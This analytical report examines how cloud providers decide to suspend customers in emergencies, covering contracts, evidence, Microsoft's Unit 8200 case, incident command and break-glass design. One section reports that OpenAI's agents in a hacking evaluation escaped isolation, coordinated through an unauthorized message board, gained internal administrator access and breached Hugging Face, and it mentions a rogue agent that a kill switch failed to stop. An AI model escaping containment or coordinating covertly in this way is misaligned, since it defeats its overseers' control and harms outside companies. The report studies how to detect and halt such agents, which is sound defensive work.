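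When the authorities step in to rescue a failing bank, EU law stops suppliers from suspending it merely because of the rescue, as long as the bank keeps paying and meeting its other main obligations. The UK has a similar rule. AWS's standard agreement allows it to suspend a customer that becomes the subject of bankruptcy or similar proceedings, so a lawyer who applied that clause to a bank under rescue could make a serious mistake. The rule would not protect the bank if the provider suspended it because of an ongoing attack from its machines.

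The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires a host that suspends a customer over illegal content or a breach of its terms to give a statement of reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. This is stricter than Google's contract, which requires reasons only on request. A provider with European customers would do well to have a template for these statements ready.

### What evidence to keep

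AWS and Google both have to be reasonable when they judge that there is an emergency, so a lawyer would want a record of what staff knew at the time. Useful records are the victims' reports, the logs that match the traffic to the customer's machines, the notice and the time it was sent, and a short note on which smaller measures staff considered and why they rejected them. Someone should write the note that night, because one written from memory three weeks later, after the customer has sued, is much less useful.

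Suspension can destroy evidence. Stopping a virtual machine usually erases its working memory, which for an AI agent could include the best record of what the agent was doing. Staff can sometimes copy the memory first, or block the machine's network traffic while leaving it running. They have to decide to do either before the shutdown, when everyone is in a hurry.

How far staff may look inside the machines depends on the provider. Google reserves the right to review a customer's data and applications when it investigates a possible violation of its acceptable use policy. AWS promises not to access customers' content except as necessary to provide its services or comply with the law, though it can ask the customer for information to verify compliance. An AWS lawyer might therefore have to decide whether inspecting the agents' files counts as necessary, a question that would be easier for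 a Google lawyer.

After the shutdown, the main danger is the automatic deletion that Google and Microsoft schedule for suspended projects and subscriptions. In the US, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, so the lawyer has to make sure someone cancels the deletion. Providers that report child sexual abuse material to the US clearinghouse must also preserve the reported material for a year.

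### Whether legal review is what slows an emergency

Lawyers can do much of this work months before an emergency. For each major customer, they can establish which contract governs which account, who has to receive notice, and whether the customer is a bank, a hospital or another organization with special protection. They can also settle the argument over AWS's two business days, draft the notice, and list the types of attack that justify acting without one. The AI company in the 2 a.m. case has tens of thousands of chips and presumably a long negotiated contract, which justifies spending a day of a lawyer's time on this preparation.

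Other questions can't be answered until the event, mainly because they depend on facts such as whether the logs are genuine, whether the customer still controls its agents, and whether stopping 40 machines would be enough. Lawyers have no special skill at answering these questions and could easily spend an hour asking the engineer to explain the logs. They also can't fully analyze new law until it is published. After the EU published its sanctions on Nayara, Microsoft's lawyers took four days, including a weekend, to reach a suspension and eight more to reverse it.

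No hyperscaler has published how long its lawyers take, so the claim that legal review slows emergencies rests on inference. A delay is plausible when a provider has to start with an unfamiliar contract at 2 a.m. It's much less plausible in a security emergency under the standard terms, because lawyers can confirm fairly quickly that those terms allow suspension, and could approve it in advance by delegating authority to a named role. However, the customers whose suspension would do the most damage are also the most likely to have unusual contracts.

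A provider could reduce the problem by getting approval for a smaller step first. The standard terms of all three companies allow partial suspension, so a lawyer could agree in advance that the engineer on duty may block outbound traffic from machines that are attacking third parties, for a few hours and with notice sent at the same time. The AI company would lose part of its service overnight, and the lawyers could read its contract in the morning before anyone decided whether to suspend the rest.

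## When the decision goes to senior executives

If the engineer blocks the attacking machines overnight, a senior executive would probably decide in the morning whether to suspend the rest of the AI company's account, because the customer is so large. Executives get involved when a case affects interests that no single team looks after, such as the provider's relations with a government. The best-documented example is Microsoft's decision to disable services that an Israeli intelligence unit was using. Microsoft announced the decision on September 25, 2025, 50 days after a newspaper described what the unit was doing.

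### What sends a case upward

Outsiders have to infer what sends a case to a provider's executives, and revenue is the most obvious criterion. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026. That was almost 11% of Microsoft's revenue. A trust-and-safety analyst is unlikely to suspend that customer on their own, even if the written rules allow it.

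Political controversy and press attention can bring a case to executives even if no one below them escalates it. Months before Microsoft acted against the Israeli unit, employees were protesting the company's work for Israel's military. At one demonstration, staff occupied the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, according to CTech's *Microsoft cuts off Israel’s Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations*.

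A national-security customer is diplomatically sensitive, and headquarters may know less about its account than the local sales office does because some of the work requires a security clearance. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in 2026, Microsoft wrote that it was reviewing how it oversees clearances in some countries outside the US, re-examining what triggers extra checks on a customer, and developing "clearer escalation pathways" between its expert teams. The last measure suggests that the old pathways had not worked well.

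The last criterion is the harm a suspension would do to the customer's own users. The trust and safety team can describe how the customer is harming its victims, and the account team can describe who a shutdown would hurt. When both harms are serious, neither team has the job of choosing between the two groups, so senior executives decide.

Senior executives can decide whether to suspend a major customer, but they take longer because an executive who hasn't followed the case needs a briefing and will probably want to consult other people first. They also have more to lose than an analyst does from suspending a big customer, because they answer for revenue and the share price.

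### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Azure to store and analyze Palestinians' phone calls. TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* summarizes the investigation. In 2021, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft then set up a separate area of Azure for the unit. The system had been running since 2022 and took in millions of calls a day. Intelligence sources told the reporters that it had helped guide air strikes.

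Microsoft had already investigated the Israeli military's use of its services. In May, Microsoft (2025) said that it had conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm, that dozens of employees had been interviewed, and that neither review had found evidence that the Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms. The executives therefore had to consider reversing a public statement less than three months old.

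Nine days after the article, on August 15, Microsoft announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry it out. The company called the new allegations "precise" and said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. On September 25, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled specific ministry subscriptions and their services, including some cloud storage and AI services.

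Microsoft had already informed Israeli officials late the previous week, about six weeks after the first article, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the *Guardian*'s story. Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* reports that a senior Microsoft executive delivered the message. The company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been within the rules, but has not said whether this was before or after the shutdown.

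Microsoft's case took about as long as Parler's, which lasted 53 days. AWS spent much of that time waiting for Parler to remove posts, whereas Microsoft spent most of its time trying to find out what its customer was doing. It is unclear when Microsoft had enough evidence to act, so its decision could have taken anywhere from a day to several weeks.

The suspension was narrow. Microsoft went on providing cybersecurity services to Israel, and Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025) notes that the company kept its other ties to the country's defense sector. The executives probably made the most difference in setting this scope. An abuse team could have established a violation, but it would have had no mandate to decide how much of a defense ministry's computing to keep running, or how to explain the decision to a government and to angry staff on the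 same day.

### Proving misuse without reading the data

Microsoft's reviewers did not open the ministry's files. Smith said they worked from the company's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He justified this on principle and also on commercial grounds, because customers will rely on a cloud provider only if they trust it with their data.

This makes misuse slow to prove. Billing records can show that a customer is storing a huge amount of data in the Netherlands and paying for AI services, but not whether the data consists of intercepted phone calls or payroll backups. To find out, reviewers have to search years of messages for one in which an employee stated the purpose, and interview people who may be reluctant to discuss it.

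Smith thanked the *Guardian* because its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) objected that, even after the review, it was still unclear what data the unit had stored and how it had used that data.

There is still a good argument for Microsoft's rule. If the company read customers' files whenever a newspaper made an accusation, hospitals, law firms and foreign governments would have reason to leave. Google's contract allows more inspection, so its executives could in principle get proof sooner, though this would somewhat reduce customers' trust.

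### The data left first

The *Guardian* found that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved its data, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Sources said that the transfer took place in early August and that the unit planned to put the data on AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the paper's request for comment. If the sources are right, the unit had probably moved the data before Microsoft announced its review, and the September suspension cut off storage that the unit no longer needed.

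Even a two-week review would have been too late to keep the data in place, so the case is a poor example of a long review letting a customer escape. Microsoft would have had to block the transfer within a few days, before it had any evidence of its own, and it would then have been holding a government's intelligence archive against that government's will. Few executives would do that based on a newspaper article, and it's not clear that they should. The suspension may still have done some good, because it cut off AI services the unit could have kept using.

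The speed of the transfer is more worrying. Moving 8,000 terabytes in five days requires a steady 150 gigabits per second or so. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes. A customer could copy it elsewhere in under two minutes at that rate. Many connections are slower, but a customer that learns its provider is considering suspension could still move a model long before the executives finish a meeting.

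### What followed in 2026

The investigation later turned to Microsoft's own staff. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after headquarters investigated the office's work with the ministry. Several managers in the office's governance department had also left, and Microsoft temporarily put the office under its French subsidiary. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* reported that investigators examined whether local employees had fully told the company's leadership how the unit was using Azure. Microsoft has said that Nadella and other senior leaders did not know the unit was storing intercepted civilian calls there.

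If that is true, the executives relied on people who had reasons to keep the customer happy. Globes described Haimovich as a prominent salesman to government, whom Microsoft had appointed partly to win more of that business. When an executive asks a local office whether an important account has a problem, the office's interest in keeping the account may influence its answer.

In its final summary, Microsoft wrote that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September 2025. It announced new guidance for employees and described a channel for reporting concerns about misuse anonymously. The summary did not mention the departures. In August, Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) reported that Amsterdam, who had run Nvidia's Israeli business for a decade, would succeed Haimovich.

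The ministry remains a customer. Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*, relaying a Middle East Eye report, describes a software license contract signed in 2024, worth about $125 million and running until 2027. Globes had expected the ministry's contract to come up for renewal at the end of 2026, on a smaller scale, so the two reports may concern different agreements. Globes also cited estimates that Israeli defense units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, whose agreements with Israel are believed to be harder for the companies to cancel.

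### When the provider owns part of the customer

A $125 million license contract is small for Microsoft, so money probably mattered little compared with politics in the Israeli case. Money would matter much more in a decision about a leading AI company, because cloud providers have often invested in their largest AI customers.

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that Amazon owned 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google owned 13.7%. In October, Bloomberg had calculated Amazon's stake at roughly 9%. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that an amended filing raised Anthropic's minimum payments to Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion and left the minimums for Amazon and Microsoft unchanged.

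Amazon has also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon has now paid all of it and holds roughly 5%. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is older and larger. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai, gives the size of OpenAI's commitment to Azure and of Microsoft's gain on its Anthropic shares.

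| Provider and customer | Provider's stake | Customer's commitment to the provider | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.7%, worth about $214 billion on the first day of trading | At least $110 billion | Asianet Newsable, Sean |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.7%, worth about $198 billion on the first day of trading | At least $121.3 billion | Asianet Newsable, Sean |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Shares that brought a $3.2 billion gain in April to June 2026 | At least $44.9 billion | 陆, Sean |
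| Amazon and OpenAI | Roughly 5% | A multi-year partnership | Insider Monkey, 陆 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025, and shrinking since | $250 billion of Azure services, announced in October 2025 | Ámbito, 陆 |

Changes in the value of these stakes can affect a provider's own results. Amazon's profit for the second quarter of 2026 was $62.6 billion, and its accounts included $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, mostly from Anthropic. If news of a suspension had cut Anthropic's first-day price by 10%, Amazon would have lost about $21 billion on paper. In early December, Microsoft's shares fell more than 3% after a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, although International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* noted that technology stocks were falling generally that day.

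The providers also resell their customers' products. Hindustan Times reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the buyers and keep a fee. A provider that suspended Anthropic might therefore disrupt its own customers who use Claude.

Amazon's contract with Anthropic is another reason for caution. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic can cancel its $110 billion commitment only if Amazon materially breaches the agreement. A mistaken suspension might count as such a breach, so an analyst's error could put the whole commitment at risk, and it is fair to want an executive to check. A justified suspension would probably leave the commitment in place. But Sean notes that Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver capacity, and the two sides could easily end up arguing over who owed what for machines that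 Amazon had switched off.

Owning shares in Anthropic gives Amazon and Google very little control over it. Their shares carry no votes, and Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board, not even as an observer. An Amazon executive worried about Anthropic's agents would have to call Anthropic, as any other supplier would.

The conflict of interest doesn't always favor the customer. Anthropic warned investors that the three providers could favor their own AI models over Claude. A provider that owns shares in an AI company also doesn't gain from ignoring a real danger, because the company would lose far more value if its agents caused a disaster than if it went offline for a day. The provider is more likely to be tempted to delay, hoping the customer will fix the problem quietly. There is no public evidence that a provider has spared an AI company from suspension because it owned part of it, but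 a provider that did so would have little reason to disclose it.

### Whether executive approval is worth the delay

The best argument for executive approval is that it makes arbitrary suspensions less likely. Google's automated action against Railway cut off a company with millions of users, and an executive who had to approve it would probably have asked why. Approval also limits what a single employee with a grudge or strong political views can do. It can also show the public who is responsible. Smith signed his notice and had to defend it to his own staff, whereas AWS said only that its leadership had not decided the Parler case outside the standard process.

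Critics respond that only important customers get this protection. The owner of SSLMate got automated emails and no reason for his suspension, while the Israeli ministry's case went to an outside law firm and the ministry got a hearing. Human rights groups also thought Microsoft had been slow to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) argued that years of reporting had given Microsoft ample reason to look more closely before the *Guardian* did. The organization called the suspension an important first step and joined five other groups in urging Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with the Israeli authorities.

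Giving only large customers a human review is unfair to small ones, but that is a better reason to extend the review to small customers than to take it away from large ones. The delay that review causes is harder to excuse when people are being harmed in the meantime. Providers could shorten it by choosing in advance which executive makes these decisions and who stands in when that person is unavailable.

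They could also deal with the conflict of interest in advance by excluding anyone who manages the investment or the sales relationship from the decision. Hiring outside lawyers, as Microsoft did, is a weaker safeguard because the company chooses them, pays them and decides how much of their work to publish. Microsoft's outside review also took about five weeks, which is too long if the customer's machines are attacking someone.

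Waiting for executive approval would do less harm in the 2 a.m. case because the engineer has already blocked the attacking machines. The engineer could do so only because someone had delegated that authority. If the engineer had needed the executive's permission first, the attack on the two businesses would have continued until the executive woke up.

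## Security incident command and the power to stop without asking

The engineer's permission to block machines at 2 a.m. is delegated authority, which usually comes with security incident command. Google has published a good deal about incident command, but mainly about repairing its own services. The best-documented case of people deciding whether to halt a dangerous AI workload is from July 2026, when OpenAI had to stop its own agents.

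### How incident command works

An emergency usually begins with the on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to answer alerts, who assigns the problem a severity level. Course notes from KodeKloud, a training company, list common labels such as P0, P1 and P2, or Sev-1 and Sev-2. Lower numbers mean more serious problems, and the level typically determines how many people are alerted and how senior they are.

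Google based its incident response system, IMAG, on the Incident Command System, a US standard for handling emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. In Google's *Incident management guide*, the incident commander coordinates the response, the operations lead runs the technical work, and the communications lead keeps other people informed. The commander makes the main decisions and leaves most of the hands-on work to others.

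In Great Circle's *Why is it important to separate the Incident Commander and Tech Lead* (2018), a practitioner who handled incidents at Google argues that one person can usually fill several roles early on, but shouldn't combine command with technical leadership, because the two jobs are so different that people struggle to switch between them. Stribblehill (2015) adds that clear roles give people more freedom, because they don't have to second-guess their colleagues. The same probably applies to a suspension, where an engineer who knows somebody else will deal with the customer can concentrate on finding the right machines.

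An engineer working at 2 a.m. may be alone and holding every role at once. Declaring an incident is how they get help, and Google's *Incident Response* advises staff to declare incidents early and often. It also advises them to keep a working record, which the next shift and the lawyers will want later.

Google's *Managing Incidents* recommends a clear, live handover of command at the end of the working day, supported by a shared document that several people can edit. Handover matters more in a suspension than in a typical outage because the case can outlast the shift. By the time an executive decides what to do about the rest of the AI company's account, the engineer who blocked the machines will be off shift. If the document doesn't explain the block, a colleague might remove it after an annoyed call from the customer.

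### Whose machines the commander can stop

A commander can restart, isolate or switch off the provider's own systems, because that is how engineers end outages. Google's guidance leaves open whether a commander may shut down a paying customer. The rest of this section is inference.

The commander has the strongest case for acting without asking when a customer's workload endangers the provider. If the AI company's agents started breaking out of their rented machines and into the software that runs other customers' machines, isolating them would be part of protecting the platform, and the standard contracts would allow it. A commander who waited for trust and safety to approve this would probably have to explain the delay afterwards.

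The 2 a.m. case is harder because the provider's services are working normally and the victims are two outside businesses. If the provider grades severity by how many of its own customers have lost service, the attack might get a low grade or not count as an incident. It would then go to trust and safety as an ordinary abuse report.

A provider could fix this by treating an attack on outsiders from a customer's machines as an incident in its own right, which would give commanders no new power over customers. The commander would then bring the engineer, a lawyer and the executive chosen in advance for such decisions into one call. They might still disagree, but they could all review the case at the same time.

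### OpenAI's warnings and decisions, May to July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate. Between July 11 and 13, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline of when staff received warnings and when they acted.

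| Time (UTC) | What staff learned or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using an unauthorized message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | After a security alert, responders trace suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. On-call staff advise that the evaluation doesn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They open a security incident and take the service offline |
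| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity linked to internal access rights |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active evaluation runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to the Hugging Face break-in, informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation from running |
| July 23 | Staff have reported all workloads using the model's family shut down |
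| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference (running a trained model) on the model most responsible and on models derived from it |
| July 29 | Staff shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model, from the same family |

The first stops on July 19 came six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. They limited the damage inside OpenAI, but protecting Hugging Face would have required an earlier decision, which OpenAI had several chances to make.

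On June 27 the responders correctly identified the source of the activity. That may have reassured them, since agents in a hacking test are expected to try to break into systems. OpenAI wrote that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, so it is unclear whether they could have stopped the run themselves or could only advise someone who could.

The decision to resume on July 7 was probably just as important. Responders had rebuilt the affected service and closed the weaknesses they knew about, but agents were back on the public internet by 00:06 on July 8. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July 5 incident had not realized that agents were communicating through an improvised message board, or why it mattered. Another team had seen signs of this in May, and the June responders had seen it too. Incident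 command depends on gathering what people know in one place, and it can't do much about warnings that arrived weeks before anyone declared an incident.

On July 19, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops. OpenAI's timeline doesn't record when somebody ordered the stop, so the time spent on assessment can't be separated from the time spent on the decision. Some of the delay was investigation, since the alert didn't identify the evaluation as the cause. Meanwhile, agents were gaining further access to OpenAI's own systems. The alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and the June 27 and July 5 incidents also fell on weekends. OpenAI has not blamed staffing for the delay, but these times suggest that the 2 a.m. case is realistic.

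Ten days then passed between the first stops and reaching the last known checkpoint. Part of that time went to a series of decisions to widen the stop from one evaluation to the whole model family, and then to all training on the model. The delay in finding the stray checkpoint, which turned up on July 29, looks more like slow execution, because staff had reported the family's workloads shut down on July 23 and presumably didn't mean to leave any out.

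Outsiders have not checked most of these response times. Two research firms, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). That analysis covered the agents' conduct from July 7 to 13, a period OpenAI had defined (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but the account of who decided what after July 19 comes essentially from OpenAI alone.

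### What OpenAI planned to change

OpenAI wrote that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its technical report describes a framework, still in development in August, that will assign severity levels to kinds of behavior and set a response for each level. These behaviors include attempts to get around restrictions, unauthorized coordination between agents, and breaking through another company's security controls. If the framework had existed on June 27, the on-call staff would have had to ask whether it covered the behavior, and the fact that the behavior came from a hacking test would have mattered less.

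OpenAI also plans to clarify who has the right to make major decisions in such an incident, including pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, notifying affected companies and approving a restart. Covering restarts is sensible after what happened on July 7. The report doesn't assign these rights to particular roles. For training runs, OpenAI plans separate thresholds for containing a problem immediately, fixing it during training, and leaving the fix until the next run.

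Some of this had taken effect by November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or public release. It also says the company has paused internal training when it needed more time to meet its standards. An internal safety group may review these judgments, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. That arrangement is better suited to a decision that can wait a few days than to an attack in progress.

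OpenAI also reports faster detection. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* says the company replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, when a model in training reached the internet, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. These figures cover only the time until a person starts looking, and on June 27 the run continued after a person had started looking.

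An order to stop can also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI, cited a later incident in which a "kill switch" did not stop a rogue agent.

### What carries over to a cloud provider

OpenAI had much less to consider than a cloud provider would, because it was halting its own research. It had no contract to check, no notice to send and no customer to lose, and the incident did not affect its products. Its staff could also read the agents' written reasoning, which a provider normally can't see.

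A provider could still take less than five and a half hours. OpenAI's responders started with a puzzling alert about access rights, whereas the engineer in the 2 a.m. case has two complaints and logs that point to particular machines. A provider may also suspect a customer's agents sooner than OpenAI suspected its own, though it may hesitate to lose the customer's revenue.

The June decision is probably the most useful part of the case for providers. If a cloud provider had noticed the activity on June 27 and called OpenAI, the on-call staff would presumably have said that it was a known test and didn't need to stop. They would have been honest and better informed than the provider, but the agents would have kept going. An analyst who asks an AI company whether its agents are under control may get the same kind of answer.

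Some of the July activity took place in a public cloud environment that OpenAI used. OpenAI's account of the response mentions no intervention by the cloud provider. The provider may have seen nothing unusual or may have left the matter to OpenAI.

A cloud provider could stop everything more easily than OpenAI could, because suspending an account also stops workloads that nobody knew about, whereas OpenAI had to track down versions of a model family across its research systems. But neither company could act beyond its own systems. OpenAI had to contact Hugging Face about the stolen credentials, and agents had also stored material in an account at another company. A cloud provider would have the same problem if the AI company's agents had copied themselves to a rival provider's machines.

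### Colonial Pipeline: anyone can stop work

For decades, some industries have given junior staff the power to stop dangerous operations. On May 7, 2021, staff at Colonial Pipeline used that power to shut down the entire system after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's computers and demand payment. The pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast.

Everyone at Colonial Pipeline may stop work if they believe the safety of its systems is at risk, its chief executive told a House committee (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). During the 2021 ransomware attack, an employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m. and told the operations supervisor in the control center, who issued a stop-work order. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped.

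The staff did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread, and they feared it would reach the separate network that controls the pipeline. Blount defended the decision in stronger terms at a Senate hearing the day before the House one, saying that a one percent chance that the control network was compromised would have justified the shutdown (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022).

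Blount was not entirely consistent about who decided. He credited the control-room supervisor in both hearings, but he also told a senator that the risk had weighed on "my decision and the employees' decision." He may have been taking responsibility for a choice his staff had already made. The supervisor may also have called someone senior, since nearly an hour passed between the discovery of the note and the start of the shutdown.

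After the shutdown, Colonial did not begin returning all its lines to service until the evening of May 12, and one senator put the number of gas stations without fuel at nearly 16,000. By the time of the hearings, investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the control network, so the shutdown may not have prevented any damage. That doesn't make it a bad decision, because the supervisor couldn't have known this at 5:55 a.m., and an attacker in control of a fuel pipeline could do physical damage.

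Colonial was less prepared to restart its pipeline than to stop it. *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, describes the pipeline regulator's allegation that Colonial was unprepared for a manual restart because it had not tested its communication plan for running the line by hand. Staff did keep the pipeline under pressure so that it could return to service sooner. A cloud provider takes a similar precaution when it stops a customer's machines but preserves the disks.

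Blount kept the decision to pay the ransom for himself. He made it after talking to lawyers and security specialists, and Colonial paid the next day. Stopping the pipeline was urgent, but the payment could wait until the evening and would be very hard to undo, so it made sense for him to decide.

Colonial resembles a cloud provider more than OpenAI does, because its shutdown hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. But its stop-work rule would be too broad for a cloud provider. A pipeline worker who misuses the rule stops the whole line, and everyone notices, while a cloud employee with the same power could quietly take a single company offline. It would be safer to give the power to a named on-call role and limit it to the temporary traffic block that lawyers could approve in advance.

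### Knight Capital: no rule for disconnecting

Knight Capital, a US stock-trading firm, shows what can happen when staff see a serious problem and have no rule for stopping it. On August 1, 2012, a faulty software installation made one of Knight's automated systems send millions of unwanted orders to the stock market over about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

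*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one account. The monitoring tool relied on people to spot problems and did not display the account's limit, so anyone watching had to know it already.

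Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident. Its technology team tried to find and fix the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers send bad orders too. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

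It is unclear whether anyone at Knight thought they lacked permission to disconnect the system. They may have kept believing they were about to find the fault. Delegated authority doesn't help much with that, because an engineer who is allowed to stop a system can still keep diagnosing instead. Colonial's staff stopped first and investigated afterwards, partly because the company had trained them to contain a threat before fixing it.

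One Knight trading group had an automatic limit that stopped trading, without anyone's approval, when losses on certain strategies passed a set level. The faulty system had no such limit, and the firm had no written rule for staff to stop trading manually at a set loss.

A cloud provider could write a rule telling its on-call engineers to block outbound traffic from any machine that is attacking outsiders if nobody has found an innocent explanation within, say, 15 minutes, and to keep investigating with the block in place. The right time limit depends on how often the engineers would be wrong and how much a few hours without outbound traffic would harm the customer.

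## Designing a break-glass procedure

A rule that lets an on-call engineer block a customer's traffic after 15 minutes is useful only if the engineer can reach the controls in the middle of the night and trusts the company to stand behind the decision. Companies prepare for this with break-glass procedures, named after fire alarms that people set off by breaking a pane of glass. The term covers both emergency access (a credential that works when the normal ones don't) and emergency authority (the right to decide without the usual approval), and a provider needs both to suspend a customer quickly.

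### Access and authority

Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic for other companies' websites, had two network failures in late 2025 in which staff had the authority to respond but couldn't reach the tools they needed. The longer outage, on November 18, lasted about two hours and ten minutes. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's own security systems blocked access in both outages, and some internal systems that staff relied on had also gone down.

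The engineer in the 2 a.m. case could easily have the opposite problem, with a login that can stop any machine in the building but no permission to stop this customer's. Knight Capital's technology staff may have been in that position. People with access but no authority tend to keep investigating, because investigating doesn't require permission.

Badly chosen approval settings can lock an organization out of administering its own systems. Microsoft warns customers of Entra, its login and identity service, that this can happen when administrators must request their powers and get approval each time. If the organization hasn't chosen any approvers, only administrators whose powers are currently active can approve requests. When no administrator's powers are active, nobody can approve a request.

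Most published break-glass guidance is about gaining access. *Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, describes breakglass as a way around an authorization system that is wrongly refusing people. AWS and Microsoft write mainly for customers who can't get into their own accounts. These documents don't discuss suspending a customer's service, so applying their advice to a suspension is an inference, though most of it carries over well.

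### What the procedure needs

Staff have to know what counts as an emergency. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* advises customers to write down which failures qualify and what staff must check before declaring one. In its example, administrators who can't log in first check both the main login service and the standby. AWS also recommends a separate process for each type of emergency, because people are tempted to use a general one for everything. A cloud provider could write separate triggers for attacks on outsiders and attacks on its own platform, each with its own checks.

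The procedure must also name who approves each action and who stands in for each approver. AWS says the approval process should work outside business hours, with secondary approvers and escalation up the management chain until somebody answers. For a suspension, it is safer to name roles than people, because people change jobs and go on vacation. The provider then has to keep an accurate, current list of who holds each role.

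Google has published the most about requiring two people to act together. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024) explains that nobody at Google can access its most security-critical services alone, even in an emergency. Staff use tools that accept only a fixed set of commands. They can run harmless commands by themselves, but risky ones, such as shutting down a service, need a second person's approval. Google makes an exception for lockouts, when the approval system might be unreachable, and keeps the keys for these emergencies offline in tamper-resistant hardware.

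Customers can get a similar effect by splitting a credential. AWS's *Break glass access* describes giving one trusted person the password and another the physical key that the login also requires. It recommends creating at least two emergency users in case one is unavailable.

Requiring two people slows the response to a fast-moving emergency. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalog of safeguards, tells organizations to consider the risk of two-person control when public safety depends on an immediate response. Getting a second person's approval might take two minutes if they are on shift but half an hour if they are asleep, and an AI agent can do a lot in half an hour. It seems reasonable to let one person take the smallest step and require two for anything larger.

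Emergency powers should also expire. Google's temporary grants typically last less than a day, and NIST recommends disabling emergency accounts automatically after a set period rather than leaving it to an administrator. Microsoft, by contrast, tells customers to keep their emergency accounts permanently active, with credentials that never expire. NIST reconciles the two approaches by distinguishing accounts created during a crisis from accounts of last resort, which an organization keeps ready for years. A provider would need both short-lived grants for the engineer on duty and an account of last resort with its key in a safe.

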